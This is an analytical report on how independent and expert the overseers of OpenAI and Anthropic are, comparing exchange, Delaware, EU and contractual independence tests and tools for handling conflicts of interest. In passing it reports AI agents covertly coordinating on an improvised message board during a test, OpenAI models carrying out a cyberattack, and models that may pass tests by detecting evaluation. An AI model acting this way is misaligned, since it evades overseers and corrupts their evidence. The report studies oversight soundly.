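OpenAI and Anthropic are both incorporated in Delaware, where judges examine a director's independence when a shareholder sues over a particular decision. They ask whether the director stood to gain personally or was "beholden" to somebody who did. A beholden director depends so much on another person, or is so close to them, that the director can't judge the matter on its merits. Because the test applies to a particular decision, a director can be independent for one vote and not for another.

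Delaware judges use no fixed amount to decide whether a fee compromises a director's independence, because a fee that a billionaire would ignore might be most of a retired professor's income. They also consider personal ties. In 2004, in a case about Martha Stewart's company, Delaware's supreme court held that friendship and a shared social circle were not enough by themselves to cast doubt on a director's independence. In 2016 it doubted the independence of a director of the games company Zynga who co-owned a private plane with the controlling shareholder.

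In the Zynga case, the court also gave weight to the board's view that two other directors were not independent under Nasdaq's rules. At that time, a board's finding under exchange rules was one piece of evidence among others.

This approach became contentious in January 2024, when a Delaware judge cancelled Elon Musk's pay package at Tesla, worth about $56 billion, partly because she found that most of the directors who approved it were too close to him. Musk moved Tesla's incorporation to Texas, and other companies threatened to leave Delaware as well. (The state's supreme court restored the package in December 2025, on the ground that cancelling it was the wrong remedy.)

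Under a March 2025 amendment to Delaware's corporation law, judges must presume that a listed company's director is disinterested in any deal to which the director is not a party, if the board finds that the director meets the exchange's criteria for independence. A shareholder can overcome this presumption only with "substantial and particularized facts" about a material interest or relationship. The fact that someone with a stake in the deal nominated the director is not enough by itself.

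The amendment also narrowed the company records that shareholders can demand before they sue, which makes such facts harder to find. As a result, Delaware law now misses most of the ties that the exchanges' tests miss, unless a shareholder can prove the tie in detail. Anthropic's directors have been able to use the presumption since the company listed in November 2026, but OpenAI's cannot because OpenAI is still private.

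### The EU panel's bar

Members of the EU's scientific panel may not be employed by an AI provider or have a contract with one during their two-year term. The European Commission applies this rule to providers of any AI system, including those that don't make general-purpose models. Under the AI Act, a bank that offers customers a chatbot under its own name can be a provider.

The regulation forbids a relationship "which could affect their independence". Under this wording, an expert may presumably still pay for a ChatGPT subscription, although that is also a contract with a provider.

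The bar has no look-back period, so a researcher could join the panel the day after leaving a developer, provided the researcher declared the old job and the Commission accepted it. Shares and relatives' jobs do not automatically disqualify anyone either, but members must update their declarations whenever their circumstances change. The Commission's officials then decide what to do, whereas under stock exchange rules a director's own colleagues decide.

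### OpenAI's promise

OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) requires most of the company's directors to be independent. Independent directors may not be employees or managers, and must have no relationship or interest that "could compromise their judgment". Taken literally, this is the strictest of the four definitions, because it covers interests as well as relationships and "could" rules out more people than Nasdaq's "would".

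But the agreement leaves this judgement to the company's board and sets no financial limits or look-back period. The ban on managers would not exclude someone who resigned as a manager last month, so the board would decide whether the old job still affected their independence.

The Foundation has some control, because the company can't change its governance guidelines without the Foundation's written approval. However, most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. The definition of independence also determines who can sit on the company's audit, pay and nominating committees, since the agreement reserves all those seats for independent directors.

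### Three candidates, four tests

Imagine an AI developer with annual revenue of $30 billion and three candidates to oversee it:

- **A chief executive.** Her firm has revenue of $2 billion and pays the developer $60 million a year for models, which it builds into a customer service product sold under its own name.
- **A professor.** The developer gives his university $3 million a year for his laboratory, half of the laboratory's budget. The university's revenue is $5 billion.
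- **A retired official.** She owns $2 million of shares in a rival developer, about half of her savings.

| | NYSE | Nasdaq | Delaware | EU panel | OpenAI's agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chief executive | Not independent | Board may accept her | Depends on the decision | Barred | Board decides |
| Professor | Board may accept him | Board may accept him | Doubtful if managers control the grant | Depends on who signed the contract | Board decides |
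| Retired official | Board may accept her | Board may accept her | Doubtful for votes that help the rival | Allowed, but must declare the shares | Board decides |

The NYSE's limit for the chief executive is 2% of her firm's $2 billion revenue, or $40 million. Her firm pays the developer $60 million, so she does not count as independent under the NYSE's test. Nasdaq's limit is 5% of the developer's $30 billion revenue, or $1.5 billion, so the same payment is only 4% of the amount Nasdaq allows.

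A Delaware court's view of her would also depend on the exchange. If the developer had listed on Nasdaq and its board had found her independent, a judge would have to start from the presumption in her favour. If it had listed on the NYSE, a judge would apply no presumption and would ask how easily her firm could switch to another supplier. The EU panel would exclude her as an employee of a provider, because her firm sells an AI product under its own name. If the firm used the models only for its own paperwork, she could probably apply.

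The professor may have the most to lose by offending the developer, yet neither the NYSE nor Nasdaq disqualifies him. The NYSE does not count gifts to tax-exempt institutions as payments. Even if the $3 million were a fee for research, it would fall below the NYSE's limit, which is based on the whole university's revenue and would be $100 million. Nasdaq counts gifts, but only for people who run the institution. A Delaware judge could consider what the grant means to the professor, including whether he would have to dismiss half his staff without it.

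If the developer also paid the professor $130,000 a year as a consultant, he would fail both exchanges' independence tests. The EU panel would also exclude him, because he would have his own contract with the developer. If he had only the grant, the contract would probably be between the developer and the university, so he would declare the money and officials would decide.

The retired official's shares are in the developer's rival and do not tie her to the developer, so the exchanges' automatic bars don't apply. But she would gain if the developer delayed a release and lost customers to the rival. A Delaware judge could treat that as a personal interest in the vote on the delay, though it would matter much less in a dispute about executives' pay. On the EU panel, she would own a stake in a company that the panel helps to supervise.

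A director who held shares in a competitor would at least be biased towards caution. She would still be abusing her position if she blocked safe products to help the competitor, and the developer could use her shares to discredit any objection she raised, however sound.

### OpenAI directors with commercial ties

Not For Private Gain counted six OpenAI directors with commercial ties to the company or its market in September 2026:

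- Sam Altman, the chief executive, has investments in OpenAI's partners and suppliers, including the fusion company Helion Energy.
- Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs Sierra, which builds customer service chatbots on OpenAI's models.
- Adam D'Angelo runs Quora, whose Poe platform is a major OpenAI customer.
- Adebayo Ogunlesi's investment firm is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centres.
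- David Vélez and Robin Vince run Nubank and BNY, which are both customers.

All six sit on OpenAI's nine-member board, which needs five independent directors. Altman can't be one of them. If the board treated every listed tie as disqualifying, only Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman would count as independent. OpenAI can therefore keep its promise of an independent majority only if the board has counted at least two of the five outside directors with commercial ties as independent.

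OpenAI describes Taylor, D'Angelo and Ogunlesi as independent. When the OpenAI Foundation announced the appointments of Vélez and Vince, it did not mention that their companies were customers or say whether the two counted as independent.

Soon after becoming OpenAI's chair, Taylor defended his position to Robison (2024) in *OpenAI Chair Bret Taylor says he’ll recuse himself*. He said that his work for OpenAI concerned governance rather than daily operations, and that Sierra bought from OpenAI "in addition to a number of others" and was not directly competing with it. He said he would recuse himself from decisions where the two companies might overlap. Reid Hoffman had dealt with a similar problem in 2023 by leaving OpenAI's board.

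The exchange rules do not apply to OpenAI while it is private, but they are a rough gauge of these ties. Based on 2024 revenue, the NYSE limit would be about $370 million a year for BNY and $230 million for Nubank. Neither bank is likely to spend that much on OpenAI's products, so Vélez and Vince would almost certainly avoid the automatic bar.

Taylor might not pass the New York Stock Exchange's test. Sierra's revenue was about $100 million a year by late 2025, so the 2% limit on its payments to OpenAI would be about $2 million. A company of that size whose product runs on other companies' models could easily pay OpenAI more. Those payments would not disqualify him under Nasdaq's rules, because the limit there would be 5% of OpenAI's revenue, which is more than $600 million for 2025.

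OpenAI has a reasonable case for accepting customers as directors. Large companies buy from most of the big technology suppliers, so a ban on customers would exclude many people who have run complex organisations. A bank also has its own reasons to want secure models. Critics can answer that customers benefit from early access and good prices, and that a customer's chief executive has little to gain from a quarrel with OpenAI. On balance, the two bankers' ties look modest, since neither bank depends on OpenAI to survive.

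D'Angelo's position is harder to defend, because he also sits on OpenAI's safety committee. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, he holds personal equity in the chip company Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the agreement with California. OpenAI could need fewer chips if it slowed training, so a large stake would give him a financial reason to oppose a pause, but the critics do not say how large his stake is. Neither exchange's rules would automatically disqualify him over Cerebras, because he does not run or control it.

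Altman's investments are much larger. The critics put them at more than $2 billion in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI. The investments do not affect the count of independent directors. In May 2026, however, the US House Oversight Committee (2026) told him that it was investigating whether nonprofits' money had inflated the value of companies in which their executives or directors held interests.

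Not For Private Gain rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with its promise of an independent board majority. It accepted that OpenAI meets a narrow definition of independence, which excludes only employees and managers. It asked the company to publish the standard its board uses, the names of the directors who meet it and the membership of the three committees, whose existence OpenAI had not publicly confirmed. A stock market listing would require OpenAI to disclose some of this, because US securities rules require a listed company to name its independent directors and describe the kinds of ties its board considered in judging them independent.

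### Ties that pass every test

The NYSE's definition of close family includes in-laws and anyone who shares the director's home, apart from domestic employees. Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei would have counted as each other's family when they shared a house. The definition does not cover friends who live apart, however close they are. A board may still treat a friendship as material, but it will rarely look for one, even though researchers have found that directors' social ties affect how they supervise a chief executive. Delaware's judges will consider friendship, but under the 2025 presumption a shareholder needs detailed evidence of it.

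A common funder is even harder to see. Dustin Moskovitz, whose foundation has paid for much of the research on AI safety, was also an early investor in Anthropic. A researcher whose institute depended on the foundation's grants could join Anthropic's board without triggering a stock exchange's automatic bar, because the money comes from an investor rather than the company. Even if the foundation never mentioned Anthropic, the researcher might be reluctant to cause trouble there.

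The tests also cover past and present jobs but not future ones. A member of the EU panel could sign a contract with a developer the day after their term ends. The member should declare any talks about the job held during the term, but the declaration would not cover a hope of being hired that nobody has yet discussed. A test of current employment would have cleared Cuéllar, the trustee who took a job at Anthropic, until the day the company hired him. Only a cooling-off period after an overseer's term would address this problem, and none of the four tests includes one.

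Overseers may also share beliefs with the people they oversee. Several of Anthropic's first trustees came from organisations close to effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways of doing good and took an early interest in the dangers of AI. Some of Anthropic's founders had links to the same movement. A trustee who believes the world is safer with a careful company at the frontier may accept a risky release that someone without that belief would question. The same can happen on a board of business executives who all assume faster adoption of AI is good.

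Disqualifying people for strong views on AI would be a mistake. The OpenAI Foundation chose Christiano partly because he takes catastrophic risk seriously, and a rule against strong views would exclude him and most other specialists. It would also give a company an excuse to reject its best-informed critics as biased. Putting people with different views on the same body is a better protection, but the four tests can't ensure this because they apply to one person at a time.

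## Expertise, time and staff

Overseers need to know which questions to ask, and they need enough time and help to check the answers. A retired judge with no shares or friends in the AI industry would meet every requirement for independence, but might not know whether a developer's safety tests were any good.

### What an overseer has to know

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how many kinds of knowledge a single case can demand. OpenAI's staff had advised in June that the test did not need to be stopped. An overseer would have needed to understand model evaluation to challenge that advice. According to Not For Private Gain, agents that were supposed to work separately had been using an improvised message board since May 12. A result credited to one agent could therefore have been the work of many. A security specialist could have judged how far the agents might get from a supposedly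 isolated machine. Someone who had managed risk in aviation or nuclear power would probably have treated the activity as a near miss, a failure that happens to cause no harm, and stopped the test until the cause was clear.

A lawyer could have worked out whether the safety committee's right of approval covers an internal test. An experienced company director might have made sure beforehand that managers had to report such events to the committee. Few people are expert in more than two of these fields, so an appointing body has to consider the mix of skills as well as each person's record.

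### Precise and vague criteria

The European Commission set unusually precise criteria for its scientific panel, listing specific skills in each of the eight fields of expertise. Under model evaluation, for example, it listed adversarial testing, in which experts try to make a model misbehave, and human uplift studies, which measure how much a model improves people's performance at a task. The Commission must also publish members' CVs, so rejected applicants can compare those CVs with the criteria.

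Precise criteria can still exclude people who should be chosen. The Commission asked for "proven scientific impact", which favours researchers who publish over engineers whose employers keep their work secret. The eight fields do not include law or corporate governance. Experience in other dangerous industries counts only indirectly, through methods such as the safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

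Anthropic's criteria for its trustees are looser. When Ben Bernanke joined the trust in July 2026, Anthropic said that trustees are chosen for expertise "across a wide range of areas". Three months later, in its registration statement, it named four fields: AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise.

OpenAI's announcements describe the strengths of people it has already picked. It called Zico Kolter "an invaluable technical director" and presented Paul Nakasone as a leading expert in cybersecurity (OpenAI, 2024). Both descriptions are fair, but a company that publishes only such descriptions can make any background look like the one it was looking for.

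Loose criteria let an appointing body choose a strong candidate of a kind nobody anticipated. A company could keep that freedom and still publish a skills matrix, a table of the skills a board needs and the members who have them. Many listed companies already publish one.

### Which skills the overseers have

A rough skills matrix for OpenAI and Anthropic, based on each person's main career, looks like this:

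| Field | OpenAI's safety committee | Anthropic's trustees | Safety and risk committee of Anthropic's board |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Testing and aligning AI models | Kolter, Christiano | Nobody | Nobody |
| Security | Nakasone (cybersecurity) | Fontaine (national security) | Nobody |
| Managing other dangerous technologies | Nobody | Nobody | Narasimhan (medicines) |
| Law | Seligman | Nobody since Cuéllar left | Nobody |
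| Other main field | D'Angelo (software business) | Shah (global health), Bernanke (economics), Stubbs (physics) | Liddell (finance and government) |

OpenAI's committee has much more technical knowledge. Kolter's research includes automated tests of model robustness. Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center, which ran some of the first outside tests for dangerous abilities in new models. The OpenAI Foundation noted that he has also worked at the US government's testing centre under two administrations. Nakasone's background became more valuable after OpenAI's own models carried out a cyberattack.

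The committee needs this knowledge more than Anthropic's trustees do, because it can hold up a particular release. The more serious gap at Anthropic is on the board's safety and risk committee. Its two members, Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, have no background in AI research. Anthropic valued Narasimhan's experience overseeing the development and approval of more than 35 medicines, and drug companies must prove that a product is safe before they sell it. That experience is useful, but it doesn't equip him to judge whether a model behaved well in a test because it had detected that it was being tested. The board members who could tell him, Dario Amodei above all, are the managers whose decisions the committee reviews.

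### Safety specialists or generalists

Mowshowitz's criticism that Anthropic's trust is a good governance body but not a safety body is fair about the present members, but the first five trustees were not mostly AI safety researchers either. Christiano was the only technical specialist among them, Jason Matheny had worked on the security risks of AI, and the other three came from charities.

Christiano left the trust in April 2024, and it has not replaced him with another alignment researcher. Richard Fontaine came from national security and had spent four years on the Defense Policy Board, which advises the Pentagon (Anthropic). Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar was a former California Supreme Court judge who had helped lead the state's working group on frontier AI. After Bernanke's arrival, Anthropic said the trustees' combined experience covered global health, national security, law, policy and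 economics. That summary left out AI safety, which came first in the registration statement.

Christopher Stubbs has shifted the trust's expertise back towards science. Kahn notes that Stubbs has written about how to keep research reproducible when AI models can give different answers to the same question. He also belongs to JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government on defence and technology. He knows how to question technical evidence, but he has not made a career of testing AI models.

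The trust's defenders have a good case for generalists. Announcing Cuéllar's appointment, Anthropic (2026) argued that advanced AI will affect global health, international security and society, so the trustees should know about more than technology. Their main job is choosing directors, which depends heavily on judging character. A former chair of the Federal Reserve has also had to make unpopular decisions in a crisis, which few AI researchers have done. Specialists may share the assumptions of the people they oversee, and a board can pay for technical advice.

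But buying advice requires knowing whom to trust. If managers say an alarming test result is harmless, a specialist can ask to see the test, while a generalist may only be able to ask whether they are sure. The trustees also advise Anthropic's leaders on critical decisions, especially those about risk, which takes more than the ability to choose good directors. At least one trustee should be able to judge whether a candidate for the board understands AI safety.

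The trust still had an empty seat in late October, and filling it with an alignment researcher would address much of the criticism without displacing a generalist. Two such researchers would be better, because the other trustees could not easily check a lone specialist and might defer to that person. On OpenAI's committee, for example, Kolter and Christiano can disagree in front of their colleagues.

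### Where independent experts could come from

People who have recently left a developer know which internal reports to ask for and where their old colleagues cut corners. This knowledge goes out of date quickly because companies replace their models and methods within months. The most useful former employees are therefore often those who feel most loyal to the company and own the most shares in it. Christiano left OpenAI in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so he has weaker ties to the company than a recent leaver would, but also less inside knowledge.

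An appointing body can require a former employee to sell their shares. This should be easier for former employees of Anthropic, which listed its shares in November 2026, than for those of OpenAI, which is still private. But selling shares doesn't remove friendships or grudges. The three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired in October 2026 know a great deal about its recent work, but OpenAI could dismiss almost anything they found as revenge.

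Universities are another source of overseers, and Kolter came from one, but they now have close ties to AI developers. Douglas Finkbeiner, the astronomer who succeeded Stubbs as an AI adviser at Harvard, had spent the previous year on leave working with Anthropic, according to The Harvard Crimson. Harvard also runs a programme that encourages professors to keep ties with industry. Two of its first three professors work in AI, Boaz Barak in a technical post at OpenAI and Michael Brenner as a researcher for Google. Kolter co-founded Gray Swan, a company that tests the defences of AI models. Academics without such ties usually cannot study a developer's strongest models before release, and those are the models an overseer most needs to understand.

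An overseer could also borrow experts from a government testing body such as the UK's AI Security Institute, whose researchers have examined unreleased models. The government would keep paying these experts, so they wouldn't depend on a developer for their salary, and they would return to their jobs after a fixed period. But governments have few such people to lend, and may want to stay on good terms with developers that submit their models voluntarily. Similarly, because Christiano kept his government job and recuses himself there from OpenAI matters, the US centre can't use one of its best experts for any work on one of the most important developers.

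### The limits of part-time oversight

Even excellent overseers can do little in a few spare hours. Kolter runs a university department, Adam D'Angelo runs a company, and Christiano works for the government. During his seven months as an Anthropic trustee, Cuéllar also sat on Harvard's highest governing body, chaired the Hewlett Foundation's board and, for most of that time, led the Carnegie Endowment.

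Surveys of American company directors have estimated that one board seat takes about 250 hours of work a year. In the Hugging Face incident, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Spending one minute on each would take a director nearly 1,200 hours, or almost five years of typical board work. Someone else therefore has to decide what a director reads, and at a developer that is usually a manager or someone who reports to one.

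Managers may pass on bad information. In the Musk trial, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, Mira Murati, testified that Sam Altman had told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). She said he had not been telling the truth. This is one executive's account of a former colleague. Murati worked at the company full time and could question its lawyers herself. An outside director who heard the same claim in a quarterly meeting would have had far less chance of noticing a problem.

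Overseers can get information from safety staff only while a developer has them. The *OpenAI Report Card* counts four safety teams that OpenAI dissolved over about two years, including the Preparedness team shortly before the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI may have moved some of the work elsewhere, but after every reorganisation a committee of outsiders has to find out again who knows what.

### When outside directors help and when they hurt

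*When Are Outside Directors Effective?* (Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas, 2010) examines how much outside directors depend on information. The effect of outsiders is hard to measure by comparing boards, because companies choose their directors. A company in trouble may recruit outsiders to reassure investors, and the outsiders will then appear to have caused the trouble.

The three economists got around this by using a change in the rules. From 1999 the American stock exchanges, and then Congress, tightened the requirements for audit committees until every member had to be independent. Some companies already complied, while the others had to bring in outsiders. The economists used this difference to estimate how the extra outsiders affected company performance between 2000 and 2005, measured by return on assets, stock returns and the company's market value relative to its assets.

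"When Are Outside Directors Effective?" found that adding outside directors to company boards made little difference to performance on average, but improved it at companies that were easy to learn about and worsened it at those that were hard to learn about. A company counted as easy to learn about if many financial analysts covered it and their profit forecasts were accurate and close together.

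AI developers are surely among the companies that outsiders find hardest to learn about. Now that Anthropic is a listed company, many analysts will follow it, but they will forecast its revenue, and even a good forecast reveals almost nothing about whether a model hides its goals. The study is therefore a reason not to expect better decisions simply from adding independent people to a safety committee.

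The study is much weaker evidence about whether outsiders make AI safer. It measured returns to shareholders, and a committee that delays a dangerous model may lower those returns by doing its job well. The outsiders in the study were also independent, but not necessarily experts in the business. Nor does the study support putting managers back on OpenAI's safety committee, since the committee would gain information but lose its independence from the people it checks. It would be better to make information easier for the outsiders to get.

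### Staff who work only for the overseers

A small technical staff could do much of this by reading raw logs, repeating a sample of the developer's tests, talking to its engineers and telling the committee which claims to doubt.

OpenAI's committee has no publicly known staff of its own. The agreements with California and Delaware require the company to give the nonprofit the people and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge, but OpenAI has not published the contract that sets out the details. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that anyone at the nonprofit worked full time on overseeing the company. The nonprofit had made its first full-time hires in March and still had no chief executive. Its announced recruits included Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, who leads the nonprofit's grants for AI resilience.

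The nonprofit could afford to hire specialists. Its stake in the company was worth close to $200 billion, and it planned to spend at least $1 billion within a year. Paying ten specialists $1 million each would use 1% of that $1 billion.

Analysts lent to the safety committee by the company would know its systems, but they would return to managers who might resent their findings. American law has addressed a similar problem since 2002 by letting audit committees hire their own lawyers and advisers at the company's expense. The California Attorney General secured a comparable right for the state to hire experts at the nonprofit's expense. The safety committee needs at least as much freedom to hire, and for that freedom to be useful, its staff would need access to unreleased models.

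Good staff may also be easier to find than good directors. Companies tend to fill boards with famous or senior people, but a 28-year-old who has spent three years testing models could be an ideal staff member. A full-time salary makes it reasonable to require staff to sell any shares in developers and do no other work for them, which is a lot to ask of a part-time director. The main risks are that developers will hire staff away and that staff will go easy on a company they hope to join. Longer contracts and a cooling-off period before joining a developer would help.

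Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to publish figures for the committee's funding and staff, and to describe the committee's access to the company's technology, so that outsiders can track all three from year to year.

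## Rules for conflicts of interest

Most people who know enough about frontier AI to oversee it have some tie to a developer, so appointing bodies usually have to manage conflicts of interest rather than avoid them. Their five main tools, from weakest to strongest, are disclosure, recusal, divestment (selling the assets that cause the conflict), cooling-off periods and exclusion. The weaker tools keep more experts available but rely more on each overseer's honesty.

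### Disclosure at three scientific bodies

Disclosure is cheap, because an overseer fills in a form and keeps the job, the shares and the vote. It also changes nothing unless somebody reads the form and can act on it. Tucker and colleagues, who want the UN's AI panel to publish its members' declarations, compare how three other international bodies handle theirs:

| Body | Who can read a member's declaration | What can happen to a member with a conflict |
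| --- | --- | --- |
| European Medicines Agency (EMA) | Anyone, in a searchable database | The agency limits the member's work or bars them from it |
| World Health Organization (WHO) | Staff, before a meeting; the WHO then discloses relevant interests at meetings and in reports | Staff exclude the member from some or all of the discussion |
| Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) | Only the IPCC's own reviewers | The member must resolve the conflict or normally leave |

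The EMA assesses medicines for the EU, and its public database lets drug companies, patients and journalists catch conflicts of interest that its staff missed or judged too leniently. Such mistakes can invalidate a decision, as in 2024, when the EU's highest court annulled the refusal of a drug for alcohol dependence because an expert the agency had consulted had a tie to a rival product.

Late disclosure of conflicts of interest can leave an organisation open to criticism, as happened to the WHO. In 2010, Deborah Cohen and Philip Carter reported in the *BMJ* that experts who helped write the WHO's 2004 guidance on flu drugs had taken money from the drugs' makers, which the guidance did not mention. Governments had since spent heavily on stockpiles of the drugs. The WHO had to defend itself for a year before a review committee found no evidence that commercial interests had influenced its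 response to the 2009 pandemic.

The IPCC adopted its conflict-of-interest policy in 2011, after a review by the world's science academies criticised it for having none. The policy distinguishes such conflicts from strong opinions. An author who firmly believes that emissions must fall, but gains nothing personally if they do, may be biased but has no conflict of interest. The IPCC tries to balance such views by choosing authors who disagree.

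Publishing declarations of interest is the better default for AI, because the same few experts serve on several bodies and outsiders can then compare what they declare. Confidential forms may get franker answers, especially about relatives, but the people who review them belong to the organisation that wants the expert's help. The European Commission publishes its panel members' declarations, but the UN had not published those of its own panel by September 2026.

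### What happened when advisers disclosed a conflict

Disclosure can also make advice worse. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) describes an experiment with 147 students, who were split into estimators and advisers. Estimators saw jars of coins briefly from a distance and guessed how much money was inside, earning more for accurate guesses. Advisers could examine the jars closely and gave the estimators written suggestions.

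The researchers paid one group of advisers when the estimators guessed accurately and the rest when the estimators guessed too high. They told only some of the estimators about this conflict of interest.

| What the adviser earned money for | Average advice | Average guess |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accurate guesses | $16.48 | $14.21 |
| High guesses, with no disclosure | $20.16 | $16.81 |
| High guesses, with disclosure | $24.16 | $18.14 |

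Advisers whose conflict was disclosed inflated their suggestions by $4 more than advisers whose conflict was not. Estimators who knew about the conflict discounted the advice by only $2.67 more, so their guesses were still higher. They earned less than estimators who did not know about it, and their advisers earned more.

The researchers suggested that advisers may exaggerate because they expect estimators to discount what they hear and because they feel that a warning gives them permission to be biased. The same team found a similar pattern in 2011 when people estimated house prices. But *Disclosing Advisor's Interests Neither Hurts nor Helps* (Ismayilov and Potters, 2013) found no significant effect in a different game, and advisers in that game did not consider biased advice more acceptable after disclosure.

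Later experiments suggest that the effect of disclosure depends on the options open to advisers and the people they advise. Church and Kuang (2009) found that disclosure worked better when the people receiving advice could punish the adviser. In Sah and Loewenstein's *Nothing to Declare* (2014), advisers could choose whether to have a conflict, and more of them avoided one if they would have to disclose it.

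The experiments are weak evidence of how much a disclosed conflict would bias an AI overseer, because a student guessing at coins has far less information and power than the Commission, which can bar a panel member from a task. They are better evidence that publishing a disclosure form may not be enough, especially at bodies whose readers can only respond by trusting the advice a little less.

### Recusal and the criminal law

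A recused overseer sits out one decision but still takes part in the others. On a company's board, recusal is often just a promise to colleagues. Bret Taylor, for example, promised to step aside when OpenAI's business overlaps with his own company's. Outsiders rarely learn whether a director kept such a promise.

For US officials, failing to recuse can be a crime. Section 208 of Title 18 of the US Code bars everyone who works for the executive branch, except the president and vice president, from taking a personal and substantial part in a "particular matter" that would affect their financial interests. The maximum sentence is one year in prison, or five if the violation is wilful.

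The law also treats the interests of some others as the official's own, including those of a spouse, a minor child, an organisation the official serves as a director or employee, and any employer with whom the official is negotiating a job. If a similar rule bound Anthropic's trustees, Cuéllar would have had to withdraw from decisions affecting the company as soon as he began negotiating his job there.

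A particular matter can be a contract with one company or a rule for a small industry, but not a policy that affects the economy broadly. Exemptions cover diversified funds and small holdings, such as up to $15,000 of listed shares in the companies involved in a case.

Recusal works badly when an overseer's conflict of interest affects all of their work. If all six OpenAI directors with commercial ties to the company or its market recused themselves from a vote on slowing development, only three of the nine would be left. Recused members can also influence the vote, because the remaining members usually know what their colleague wants.

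### Paul Christiano's two roles

When Paul Christiano joined OpenAI's nonprofit board in September 2026, he was a senior technical adviser at the US government's testing centre, then called CAISI. A footnote to the OpenAI Foundation's announcement said that at CAISI he would recuse himself from all matters related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

Sources differ on whether he still held the government job. Axios described it in the past tense, but the foundation's announcement, which is the better source, used the present tense. Financial News' *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (2026) reported that he had left CAISI but still advised a safety office under the Commerce Department. CAISI was itself part of that department, so this may be a garbled description of the same job.

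Christiano has said that he held no OpenAI shares when he joined the government and holds none now. But section 208 treats the foundation's financial interests, including its large stake in OpenAI, as those of its directors. Without a waiver, Christiano could therefore commit a crime by working on the government's tests of OpenAI's models.

His recusal from all other evaluations protects OpenAI's competitors. A bad result for a Google model could help OpenAI, and Google might not want to submit an unreleased model to an office where one of OpenAI's overseers could study it.

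The recusal doesn't change what Christiano already knows. He had designed and run government tests of leading companies' models, according to Financial News. Federal law forbids officials to reveal trade secrets, but he may find it hard to separate these from his general sense of a competitor's progress. The footnote also covers only his government work. The announcement did not say whether he would step aside at OpenAI if its safety committee discussed a government test, a discussion that could require him to judge his colleagues' work.

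The government's testing centre loses most of the work it hired him to do. It can't use him to test any developer's models, and he might even be barred from working on general standards for frontier AI, because they would affect a small group of companies that includes OpenAI. He could probably still help with basic research on testing methods. If he had resigned, the centre would have lost only slightly more, and most of the doubt about his loyalties would have been removed.

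Public criticism focused more on Christiano's ties to OpenAI than on the recusal. Financial News reported suspicions that AI companies were hiring officials to influence regulation, but also the view that his appointment could strengthen safety work. Christiano also posted his statement on LessWrong as *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, where readers debated it in the comments.

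One critic wrote that affiliation with OpenAI had led safety researchers, including Christiano and the critic, to behave in "low-integrity ways". The critic also argued that AI companies had captured much of the safety field, and resigned from Constellation, a research centre where Christiano's views are influential. A defender replied that some thoughtful people should join powerful institutions, even if they can no longer speak freely in public, and others should stay independent. Another commenter thought technical work for OpenAI was unethical but this role was defensible, and trusted Christiano to resign and explain why if necessary.

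Readers then raised the exit agreements in which former OpenAI employees had promised not to criticise the company. Christiano had never publicly said whether he had signed one. He confirmed in the comments that he had signed the standard agreement, but disputed a critic's account of what it meant legally and in practice. The commenter who had trusted him to speak out found his explanation reasonable.

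In May 2024, OpenAI said it would release former employees from clauses that barred them from criticising the company. Before then, the Alignment Research Center, run by former OpenAI employee Paul Christiano, had tested GPT-4 for OpenAI. A declaration form that covered only jobs, shares and grants would not have revealed that a tester had agreed to such a clause.

In November, after joining the board, Christiano told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that developers should stop improving their training algorithms for now because their security was too weak to prevent theft, according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026). He admitted that few people shared this view, stressed that he was speaking as a private citizen, and did not say where anyone else at OpenAI stood. The interview shows that he can still criticise the industry in public, though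 outsiders can't tell how hard he pushes the same view in the committee.

### The waivers for David Sacks

An official who can't recuse can ask for a waiver. Under section 208, the person responsible for appointing the official may grant one by deciding in writing that the financial interest is not substantial enough to affect the official's work. Members of federal advisory committees can also receive a second kind of waiver under the law if the need for their services outweighs the conflict.

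David Sacks, a venture capitalist, became Donald Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in 2025. He couldn't have done the job while recusing himself from either subject. The White House counsel's office gave him a waiver for cryptocurrency in March and a separate one for AI later that year. By the time he received the first waiver, Sacks and his firm, Craft Ventures, had sold more than $200 million of cryptocurrency-related investments, including at least $85 million of his own.

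The waivers allowed Sacks to work on policies that could affect the investments he kept. In November 2025 *The New York Times* counted 708 of these investments in technology companies, including at least 449 with ties to AI. His spokeswoman said that he had followed the ethics rules and that government service had cost him money.

Officials deciding whether to grant a waiver may compare the value of a holding with the person's total wealth. This makes sense, because $100,000 would tempt most people more than it would tempt a billionaire. But it also lets the richest officials keep the largest stakes, which can be worth millions even when they are a small part of a person's fortune.

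A waiver also leaves the decision to an office that has a reason to approve it. The White House wanted Sacks in the job, and its own lawyers decided whether his investments mattered. The public can ask to see such waivers, but by then the official has usually started work. For an overseer of AI developers, an outside ethics office should have to approve any waiver before the official starts.

### Ian Hogarth's divestment

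Selling an asset removes the financial interest, so nobody has to watch how the owner votes. How well this works depends on which assets the owner has to sell. For example, when Ian Hogarth became chair of what is now the UK's AI Security Institute in 2023, the government said he had agreed to sell his stakes in companies that built foundation models, the large models behind products such as ChatGPT, or tools for making those models safe.

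This rule covered the companies the institute was most likely to test, or whose safety tools it might buy. It did not cover every AI start-up, and Hogarth remained a partner at the venture capital firm Plural. A start-up that builds products on someone else's model can still gain or lose a lot from a government's attitude to AI, so the UK had to rely on disclosure and recusal for conflicts like these.

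Even so, the UK's solution was cleaner than the American waivers for Sacks, because it removed the most direct conflicts. It was also easier to achieve, because Hogarth ran a small testing body with a fairly narrow job, whereas Sacks advised on almost everything the US government did about AI.

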